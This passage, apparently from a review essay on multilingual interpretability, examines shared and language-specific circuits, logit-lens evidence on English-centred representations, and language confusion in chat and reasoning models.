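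In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while a separate group of features tracked the language of the prompt and determined whether the answer was "big", "grand" or "大". Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed minor contributions, so a feature can be active in a language without mattering much to the answer.

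The researchers then swapped parts of the circuit. When they suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, again from an English prompt, the model produced the word for "cold" in that language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These swaps are close to a direct transfer test and are better evidence of shared function than any overlap score. However, the synonym features took effect only at about four times their natural strength, a threshold that was roughly the same in all three languages.

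To see whether the example was typical, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. Their baseline was pairs of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which controls for features that respond to almost any text. Translations shared many features in the middle layers and few in the first and last layers. Features overlapped more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and found a similar pattern. Features were highly similar across languages, and language-specific processing occurred in the later layers.

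The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, but the antonym features seem to act partly by changing where heads attend, so the graph can't show how "small" turns into "large". Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish. English has a special status in the circuit, which raises the separate question of whether the shared features are neutral between languages.

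A model that can give a fact in English often can't give it in Italian, though it should be able to if languages share concepts. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian.

The researchers used attribution patching to trace the neurons and heads behind such answers. Many neurons were used in several languages. One responded to text about the United States, and another fired just before "Washington" in English, Spanish or Italian. Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Italian example, a head that had picked out America in English picked out Canada. When the researchers amplified the neurons for America and suppressed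 those for Canada, the model answered "Washington" in Italian too, so it had the fact but had failed to retrieve it.

The model uses the same components in both languages, but they work less reliably in one of them. A gap in performance between languages is therefore poor evidence that a model uses separate circuits for them.

Sun and colleagues tried to repair the fault by training only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% in Japanese, and it also rose in the other seven languages, including English. Training the whole model on the same data raised Japanese accuracy to 22% but cut English accuracy from 23% to 12%. The gains in other languages suggest that the training improved something the languages share. It is less clear that this was the circuit the researchers had found, because training 100 of the lowest-ranked heads instead still raised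 average accuracy across the eight languages by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the top 40.

Their ablations have a similar weakness. Removing the top 40 heads reduced accuracy almost to zero, whereas removing random heads had no effect. But Li and Subramani warned that random heads are a weak baseline, and the study did not test how removing the top 40 affects an unrelated task.

### Neurons that respond to one language

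Other researchers looked instead for parts of a model that serve a single language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used way to find them. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning its value was above zero. A language-specific neuron is active mainly on text in one or two languages.

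Their score is an entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. If p_k is the share of tokens in language k that activate the neuron, they first divide each p_k by the sum over all languages, so that the results q_k add up to one. Then

entropy = −Σ q_k log q_k

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in one language and 5% in each of four others. These rates sum to 0.80, so they normalise to 0.75 and four values of 0.0625, which gives an entropy of 0.91. A neuron equally active in all five languages has the maximum entropy, 1.61. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required each to reach a minimum activation rate in at least one language. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, that minimum was 51.5%.

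*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron with a low score may still serve more than one language. If the neuron in the example were active on 60% of tokens in two languages instead of one, its entropy would be 1.09, still well below the maximum. The 1% cut-off also fixes in advance how many neurons are labelled language-specific. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 in the largest Llama 2, but that is 1% of its 2.29 million neurons, and the method would return a similar number even if the model shared nearly everything between languages.

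The method can reveal where these neurons are and what they do. In the largest Llama 2, about 7,000 were in the second layer. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four layers had over 1,000 each. The low counts in the middle layers match the sharing that Lindsey and colleagues found there with a very different method. English had only 836 such neurons, while each of the six other languages had about 5,000 to 6,200.

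Switching off a language's neurons made the model worse at that language. When the researchers switched off the Chinese neurons, the average score for the model's Chinese answers, which GPT-4 graded out of ten, fell from 4.30 to 2.46. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. But related languages often got worse too, so many of these neurons seem to serve a group of languages rather than just one. French scored 2.50 without the French neurons and 2.57 without the Spanish ones. Chinese and Japanese had about a quarter of their neurons in common, possibly because the two languages share characters.

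*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes neurons that move a representation into the space shared by all languages from neurons that move it back out. The neurons that move it out were mostly language-specific, while most of those that move it in were not. This suggests that models share more neurons across languages for reading text than for writing it.

Language-specific neurons would be more useful if developers could adjust them to improve a model's performance in a language it handles poorly. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. They trained the models in English either to judge whether one sentence follows from another or to answer questions about a passage, then tested them on the same task in Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. During the test, they set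 the target language's neurons to values typical of that language.

On the first task, this raised Llama's accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, but lowered it in Vietnamese. On the second task, the results were erratic. The share of exactly correct Chinese answers rose from 56% to 61% with one way of choosing and setting the neurons, and fell to 3% with another. Fine-tuning the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and gave about the same results as fine-tuning random neurons.

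One would expect this if these neurons mainly turn words into shared representations and back, and the reasoning takes place elsewhere. Mondal and colleagues favour a different but compatible explanation, that the neurons have several functions at once and that overwriting them destroys information the task needs.

They also report that setting the neurons to zero greatly increased perplexity but did little harm on the tasks. This holds for judging sentences, where Llama lost at most 1.5 percentage points with neurons selected by entropy, but not for answering questions. With the same neurons set to zero, exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. The difference may reflect the role of these neurons in producing text, since answering questions requires words in the target language and judging sentences requires only a label.

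*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) explores whether neurons shared by several languages could help transfer to low-resource languages. It also cites earlier work on BLOOM which found that similar languages do not necessarily share many neurons.

### How a second language changes the first

If two languages use the same middle layers, learning one may change how the model represents the other, an effect that overlap scores don't capture. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, tested this with 40 small models of 310 million parameters each, some trained on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. All had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

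Separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's representations to best match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts lay along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. For example, "wedding dress" might lie nearer to red in a model that also learned Chinese. Finally, they took each difference between a bilingual and an English-only model and subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different random starts.

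A difference remained in all 32 comparisons. It was tiny in the token embeddings (0.014 on average) and much larger in the representations that the layers build from them (0.386). It was largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing.

The size of the difference depends on what the comparison holds constant. When both models saw the same amount of English, the median difference was 0.16 to 0.18. When both trained for the same total number of steps, it was 0.32 to 0.53, but the bilingual model had seen only half as much English. No pair could match on both counts. Each bilingual condition had only one training run. The study measured internal representations, so nobody yet knows whether the models' English output would differ.

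The result counts against the two languages having fully independent circuits, since there would then be little reason for English concepts to move. It also undermines the idea that a second language is added to an English core without changing it. But it doesn't prove that the languages share circuits, because competition for the same limited parameters could also move English concepts, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge.

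Overlapping vocabulary can also make languages appear to share circuits. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) trained models on Dutch and English and varied whether words with the same spelling had the same embedding in both languages. The models mostly kept the two languages separate. When the languages shared embeddings, words that exist in both became easier to predict, even false friends, whose meanings differ. Frequency explained most of the effect, because the models had seen those spellings more often. Researchers studying related languages that share an alphabet should rule out this frequency effect before attributing a result to shared meaning.

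### Languages learned together and languages added later

All these studies compare languages within finished models. Gidi and colleagues also followed a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model from 1,000 to 300,000 training steps. The correlation between languages' agreement maps tended to rise throughout, so the shared circuit developed gradually while the model was learning all of its languages. They also checked the effect of instruction tuning in five models and found no consistent change.

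Joint training favours shared circuits. When an attention head begins to track the subject of a French verb, the model can immediately use it for Spanish and Italian sentences too, and training on all three languages then pushes its weights in much the same direction. When a language is added later, the heads already have settled roles that its data did not help shape. This could make reuse more likely, because a working circuit is available from the start, or harder, if the circuit depends on features of English that the new language lacks.

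The single-language models GPT-2 and CPM learned nearly the same procedure for finding a name, though they share no weights. If an English model started to learn Chinese, it could connect Chinese names to its existing name-copying heads, or its little-used heads could learn to carry out the same steps. The results from GPT-2 and CPM don't guarantee either outcome.

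## Is the shared representation English or neutral between languages?

Suppose a developer trains an English-centred model on Basque. If the middle layers work in English, the model has to learn to translate, with early layers turning Basque words into English ones and late layers turning them back. If the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language, the model can map Basque directly to those concepts, as it does other languages. The model reuses its middle layers in both cases, but a model that works in English should have more trouble with distinctions that English doesn't make, and may also carry the cultural biases of English text into Basque.

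### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

Much of the evidence for English comes from the logit lens, a way of turning a model's intermediate activations into words. A model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

p(next token at layer ℓ) = softmax(U h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, U is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a rough estimate of what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

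*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training data were 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave "fleur". The last layer produced the right answer, "花", but some earlier layers produced "flower", although the prompt contained no English. In other prompts, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens with single-token English equivalents, so they could read each word's probability directly.

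In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2 works with concepts that lie closer to English words because it was trained on so much English, rather than translating everything into English. They also measured how closely the stream lines up with the output tokens' vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. In the 80-layer model, this figure stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the prediction switched to Chinese. Most of the middle-layer stream therefore doesn't directly affect the next token, and that part can't be read with the lens.

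### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim, in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, that models determine the meaning of their output in a representation space close to English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles seldom passed through English.

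The researchers also tested whether English has a causal role. They built steering vectors by subtracting the activations for one word from those for a contrasting word, and added these vectors to the stream while the model wrote:

v = h(love) − h(hate), then h ← h + γv

The number γ sets the strength of the steering. Steering succeeded if the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. Vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from text in the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were neutral between languages, vectors from every language should work equally well.

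But I would expect English vectors to do better even in a neutral space, because a model that has read far more English probably represents English words with less noise.

 

Another of their experiments suggests that languages share a representation. They blended a model's activations for "the capital of Canada" with those for the Dutch equivalent. Accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, and blending mainly changed the language of the answer.

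### Averaging a concept across languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept separately from its language. They gave the model one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they patched layers up to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. From about layer 12 it wrote "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 16 it wrote "book" in Italian. The model had determined the output language before the concept, and patching could change one without the other.

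For their main experiment, they took the activations for "book" from prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and averaged them. They then put the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each representation is the sum of a concept and a language, then

average = z_book + (1/5) Σ z_language

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate. In fact, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the researchers used a single source prompt. Averaging several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. The improvement also appeared in other models, including Aya 23.

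This is strong evidence against separate German and Russian concepts of a book, but it doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model had already turned all five words into something like the English "book", their average would work just as well. The test also used only simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues say they did not study words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Such words would be a harder test because English has no ready equivalent.

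Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models have a semantic hub, a middle-layer representation in which inputs with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language or format. They compared models' activations on 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. Activations were more similar for a sentence and its translation than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama, for the Chinese-centred Baichuan-2 and for BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

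Under the logit lens, Llama's middle layers looked English when the model processed Chinese text, and Baichuan-2's looked Chinese when it processed English text. BLOOM's middle layers showed no clear language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. A hub can therefore exist without resembling any one language. Wu and colleagues describe the hub as "scaffolded" by the model's dominant language when it has one.

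They also steered Llama 3 to write more positive or negative text in Spanish and Chinese. Steering vectors from English worked about as well as vectors from the language of the text. This result fits a neutral hub better than Schut and colleagues' result does. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so the advantage of English may not be general.

### Models trained with and without English

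Llama and BLOOM differ in much more than their mix of languages. To isolate the effect of the mix, Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of each model's data, and the other four languages made up the rest in equal parts. They trained another model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English.

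They then trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind of network that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder reads the input h_ℓ to the MLP block at each layer and converts it into feature activations:

z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty during training keeps most features inactive at any moment. From these features, the transcoder reconstructs the output of the MLP block at layer k:

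m_k ≈ Σ (over ℓ ≤ k) D_ℓ→k z_ℓ + c_k

The matrices D let a feature contribute directly to its own layer and every later one. Without them, each layer might have its own copy of the same feature, which would make the circuit harder to trace.

The researchers gave each feature a multilingual score. They counted the text sequences in each language that activated it, calculated the entropy of each language's share of the total, as Tang and colleagues did for neurons, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

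Average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared features don't depend on English. In 4-layer models, all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size, but the smaller models were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, so size may not be the only reason.

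The score can't show whether a shared feature is neutral, because a feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1 even if it lies closest to an English word. Harrasse and colleagues do report that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose with the share of English, from 77% at the lowest share to 84% at the highest. But these figures are hard to interpret because they seem incompatible with the stated definition. It requires at least half of the sequences that activate a feature to come from its language, so a feature could belong to two languages only if each supplied exactly half of those sequences.

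### What fine-tuning changed

The same study provides more direct evidence on reuse by comparing models before and after fine-tuning on Arabic, German or Chinese. For each language, Harrasse and colleagues continued training the original transcoder on the fine-tuned model's activations, then compared each feature with its earlier version.

Fine-tuning changed the late layers most, where the altered features raised the probability of words in the target language. These features also had larger norms, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as stronger activation. The early layers became better at assembling words from fragments after training on Arabic or German, but worse after training on Chinese, perhaps because the model then relied more on memorisation. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the model's existing features and the links between them.

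In a model trained on 90% English, the Arabic circuit for completing 'The opposite of "men" is' lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most other languages. Activating that group made the model give the right Arabic answer, so the later layers could evidently use these features in Arabic. This makes it plausible that fine-tuning could help by activating existing features more strongly, but the intervention doesn't show that fine-tuning has this effect.

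The conclusion about reuse comes from three fine-tuned versions of a small model. All three languages were already in its pretraining data, so the experiment strengthened known languages rather than adding a new one. The researchers also counted a feature as highly changed if its direction had turned by more than 60 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.5). Some of these features may be closer to new ones than to stronger versions of old ones. Starting from the old transcoder could hide this, because every feature begins as a copy of an existing one. The finding that changes concentrate in the late layers is better supported than the claim that they strengthen existing features.

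### Does the logit lens favour English?

The lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, and Llama 2's vocabulary is weighted towards English. In Wendler and colleagues' word lists, only 13% of Russian words, 43% of German words and 55% of French words were single tokens. A neutral concept might therefore match a whole English word more easily than a fragment of a Russian one. When Llama 2 repeated words, the English phase was weakest in Chinese, where every word was a single token. But English still came first when the model translated into those Chinese words, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

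Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with two alternatives on the same activations. The tuned lens first applies a trained transformation that predicts the model's final state from an earlier one. The other method, which does not use the vocabulary, models each language's typical activations as a cluster and calculates which cluster a new activation most resembles. On questions in many languages, the logit lens assigned far more probability to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the task.

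Neither the tuned lens nor the cluster method settles whether the shared representation is English or neutral. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it could turn an English intermediate state into the French word that the model eventually writes, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The cluster method may respond to a language's script or tokenization. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of the model. We would also expect the methods to disagree if Dumas and colleagues are right that concept and language are separate parts of the residual stream. The language part could place an activation in the French cluster while the concept part is nearest to an English word.

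Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to look for an English signal in Gemma-3-4B. They took sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the activations at the last prompt position from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, copying at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, even if the activations came from an unrelated sentence. Content began to transfer only at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying from a language in which the model answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question never gave accuracy much above chance.

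The English signal therefore affects the output and isn't just a product of the lens. It can also be separated from content, so it doesn't show that the model encodes content in English. The copied runs had been asked for English, so a signal to write in English is expected. Better evidence for an English default is that this signal appeared at layer 16, whereas other target languages were settled only at about layer 24.

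### What the two views have in common

Most of these results fit a model whose concepts are shared between languages but lie closer to the language that dominated its training. Function words seem to be an exception, whether the shared representation is English or neutral. Harrasse and colleagues found that circuits for predicting prepositions stayed mostly language-specific, and Schut and colleagues found that such words seldom pass through English. The English and neutral views conflict only if "working in English" means translating into English words. Sharing doesn't require such translation, since it also occurs in BLOOM and the model trained without English, but a model like Llama 2 might still translate.

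Continued pretraining can also change which language the middle layers resemble. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama with Swallow, a version of Llama trained further on Japanese. On Japanese tasks, Llama's middle layers predicted English words, while Swallow's assigned a noticeable probability to Japanese words. In LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese together, English was almost absent from the middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

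Continued pretraining may have moved Swallow's shared concepts closer to Japanese, or added Japanese representations alongside them. Alternatively, the middle layers may have hardly changed, and the logit lens may return different words for the same activations because continued pretraining altered the output matrix. Applying Llama's original output matrix to Swallow's middle layers would help distinguish a change in the concepts from a change in the matrix.

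## How does a model choose which language to write in?

If a model's middle layers represent a concept in the same way for every language, a later step has to turn that concept into "big" in English or "grand" in French. This step sometimes fails, and the model answers in a language the user did not ask for. For example, a user may ask in Korean what concrete is made of and get a correct explanation in English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this language confusion.

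A model that gives the right answer in the wrong language can produce the content but can't reliably control which language it writes in. A model learning Korean could therefore reuse everything it has already learned and still need something new to write in Korean.

### Measuring language confusion

Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark covering 15 languages. In one part, the user writes in a language and expects a reply in the same one. In the other, an English prompt asks for a reply in a different language. A language-identification program checks every line of each response, and the main score is the line-level pass rate:

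LPR = |R \ E| / |R|

Here R is the set of all responses and E is the set of responses with at least one line in the wrong language. If 8 of 100 responses contain such a line, the pass rate is 92%, even if every other line is in the right language. A second score detects single words in the wrong language. Other studies use different criteria, so their pass rates aren't directly comparable. *TLPO* (2026), for instance, fails a response if even one word contains a character from outside the target language's character set.

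When users wrote in the language they wanted the reply in, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B passed a check of the reply's language on 95.7% of Spanish prompts, 7% of Japanese prompts and no Korean prompts. The later Llama 3.1 70B passed on 99% across all languages, so a model can avoid severe confusion about which language to use.

The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a low pass rate could simply mean that the model is bad at Korean. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) compared language confusion with how well models transfer a task from one language to another. The two were moderately correlated for some tasks, but not consistently across tasks or models. This suggests that controlling the output language is a separate problem.

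### Where the switch fails in Llama 3

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) looked for where language confusion arises inside the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. That model's average pass rate was 36.5%, compared with 96.8% for a version tuned on conversations in many languages.

They first tested how much of the confusion depends on the confusion point, the place where a response switches to the wrong language. They replaced the first wrong-language token with the token that the multilingual version produced for the same prompt, then let Llama 3 continue. The average pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. Italian rose from 34% to 86%, but Korean only from 23% to 45%. Much of the confusion therefore continues because of the words already in the response. After one English word the model tends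 to write more English, and a single word in the right language is often enough to keep it in that language.

They then applied the tuned lens just before the confusion point. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens were English and how many were in the prompt's language. They did the same for responses that stayed in the right language. In both groups, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers. The right language overtook English in the last few layers of the successful responses, while English stayed ahead in the failed ones.

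Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the failed cases. In each one, the next token was in the wrong language, usually English, so that language was bound to score highly at the final layer. The similarity between the two groups until shortly before that layer is more informative. But the lens only shows where a difference becomes visible, and its cause could lie earlier. Dumas and colleagues could change the output language of Llama 2 7B by patching as early as about layer 12 of 32.

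Finally, Nie and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible. They scored each neuron by how much its output raises the probability of the wrong-language token w:

importance = log p(w | h + A + v) − log p(w | h + A)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer, A is what attention adds to it and v is the neuron's contribution. If v raises the probability of an English word from 10% to 12%, the importance is log 1.2, or about 0.18. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. But the score itself favours late neurons, because it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output and misses what early neurons do through later layers.

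The researchers then set 100 neurons to zero, choosing them in three ways. The table gives the average share of lines in the right language, which is a more lenient measure than the pass rate.

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Those most often among a response's 300 highest-scoring neurons | 35.8% |
| Those with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
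| Those whose importance fell most in the multilingual version | 77.8% |

The second row is a control showing that zeroing an arbitrary set of 100 prominent neurons doesn't help. The best edit also did little damage elsewhere, lowering accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and by 0.2 on sentiment. Nie and colleagues say that the edit matches multilingual tuning for most languages, which seems too generous. The multilingual version wrote about 98% of its lines in the right language, while the edited model did so for only 50% in Japanese and 40% in Korean.

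Still, the edit only removed something from the model, which then wrote far more Arabic, German and Hindi, so Llama 3 must already have had the means to write these languages. Both models in the comparison are instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how continued pretraining affects the choice of language.

### Changing the output language on purpose

Making a model write in a chosen language is a harder test than stopping it from writing English. Harrasse and colleagues tried this in the small multilingual models they had trained. In the late layers, they found a few features that were active on 50% to 100% of tokens in one language, whatever the text was about. These features drew on early-layer features and on the token embeddings, so the late layers seem to use information about language that is available from the start.

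The model's late features for a language influence which language it writes in but don't fully control it. The researchers set these features to zero for one language and added those for another, using activation values from a translated prompt. When the model had to complete a sentence about the four seasons, for example, the right word in the new language rose substantially in its ranking. Getting that word to first place usually required changing further features or searching for the right strength.

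Dominant languages had fewer of these features than other languages did. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found far fewer language-specific neurons for English than for other languages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is the model's default, so the model needs few features to select it.

### Does adaptation create the confusion or cure it?

Further training can do either. Marchisio and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning on prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese:

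| Model | Pass rate before tuning | Pass rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The most likely reason for the contrast is the language of the tuning data. To test this, the researchers tuned the base version of Command R. Tuning on English data alone lowered its pass rate across all 15 languages from 86.2% to 77.8%. When 10% of the data was multilingual, the rate rose to 98.3%.

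Putting five worked examples in the prompt also fixed the base model, without changing any weights. It then passed 99% of the time, even though the examples were in different languages from the question. The base model could evidently control its output language. Some of its failures without them were probably misunderstandings of the task, since it often translated a question instead of answering it. English-only tuning makes models answer in English, but Nie and colleagues' edits suggest that it leaves much of their ability to write in other languages intact.

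Training examples whose questions and answers are in different languages can have a similar effect. *CC-Tuning* (2025) found frequent confusion in models trained with an earlier method for transferring knowledge between languages, and traced it to such examples.

*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general cause, which is that ordinary training never explicitly penalises mixed-language text. During pretraining of the small model SmolLM2, the loss fell both on Korean answers and on answers that mixed Korean with other languages. But the loss can fall on both while the model still assigns a clearly higher probability to one of them. Adding an explicit penalty during fine-tuning almost eliminated confusion, but fine-tuning on Korean answers without the penalty worked nearly as well. A shortage of Korean answers in the tuning data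 therefore explains these results about as well as the missing penalty does.

The evidence for continued pretraining is less direct. Harrasse and colleagues found late-layer changes after fine-tuning that should make the target language easier to select, but their models already knew that language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found that leaving English out of the new data did not affect perplexity but damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Such examples corrected Command R's output language, so they might work less well on a model adapted without English.

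Perplexity is also a poor measure of language confusion. On Basque text, it measures how well a model predicts the next word when the preceding words are already in Basque. A chat model has to start its reply in Basque and stay in Basque wherever it could switch. A developer could therefore see low perplexity on Basque after continued pretraining, instruction-tune the model on English conversations, and end up with a model that can write Basque but answers in English.

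### Reasoning models that switch languages

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times and the training makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can write its workings in any language.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training Llama 3.2 3B with verifiable rewards on arithmetic problems in Ukrainian. During training, the share of Ukrainian words in the model's responses fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. Attempts in English succeeded more often, so the training reinforced them. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian almost entirely prevented the switch, but accuracy rose less.

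The switch away from Korean depended on how hard the problems were. Qwen 2.5 1.5B still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after training on easy Korean problems, but only 14.5% after training that included harder ones. In these cases, the change of language looks like a learned strategy for getting the right answer.

Reasoning models seem to keep control of their output language even when they mix languages in their workings. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that such models mostly gave the final answer in the language of the prompt. Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. It also increased with distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. When the researchers allowed only Latin script in the workings, accuracy on logic puzzles in Hindi rose by between 44% and 115% in relative terms.

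Switching languages doesn't always help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese maths problems. A related model without this kind of reinforcement learning did so in 8.8%, though the two models also differed in other parts of their training. Forcing QwQ to use only Chinese lowered its score by 5.6 percentage points on one set of maths problems but improved its results on questions from China's university entrance exam. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 reasoning traces and found that accurate switches were associated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones.

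Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, tested how far a reward can determine which language a model writes its reasoning in. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, rewarding them for reasoning in either English or the language of the prompt. On languages seen in training, models rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9% of attempts, and models rewarded for using English did so in 90.7%. Reasoning in English gave better results, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

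A reward can't reinforce a language that a model never uses, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing its workings in the prompt's language only where at least 2.5% of its initial attempts already did so. The reward made this occasional behaviour reliable.

Models that Dobler and colleagues trained on eleven languages also matched the prompt's language in Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which were not in the training data. They seem to have learned a general rule to match the prompt's language. When prompted in unseen languages, models trained on a single language used that language for 51% of their attempts and the prompt's language for only 35%.

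### A separate control or a preference for English?

A small bias toward English might explain all this without a mechanism for choosing the output language that is separate from the circuits that determine the content. Suppose a model slightly raises the probability of frequent English tokens in every context. Whenever the right Korean word isn't clearly the most probable, the model writes an English word instead and then continues the response in English.

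Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, show where such a head start could come from. A token's score is the product of the final residual stream h and the token's vector e in the output matrix:

score = h · e = |h| |e| cos(h, e)

The cosine measures how well the token fits the context, but a longer vector also raises a positive score. Suppose a Hebrew word has a cosine of 0.55 and a Chinese word has a cosine of 0.50, but the Chinese word's vector is 20% longer. If the other lengths are 1, the Chinese word scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.55.

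In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts other than Chinese, Japanese and Latin. At confusion points, a token in the right language was among the top three candidates 99.3% of the time, so a small advantage could decide which token the model picked. Consistent with this, Marchisio and colleagues found that an average of 3.6 tokens were likely enough for the model to pick at nine confusion points in Command R's Chinese responses, compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

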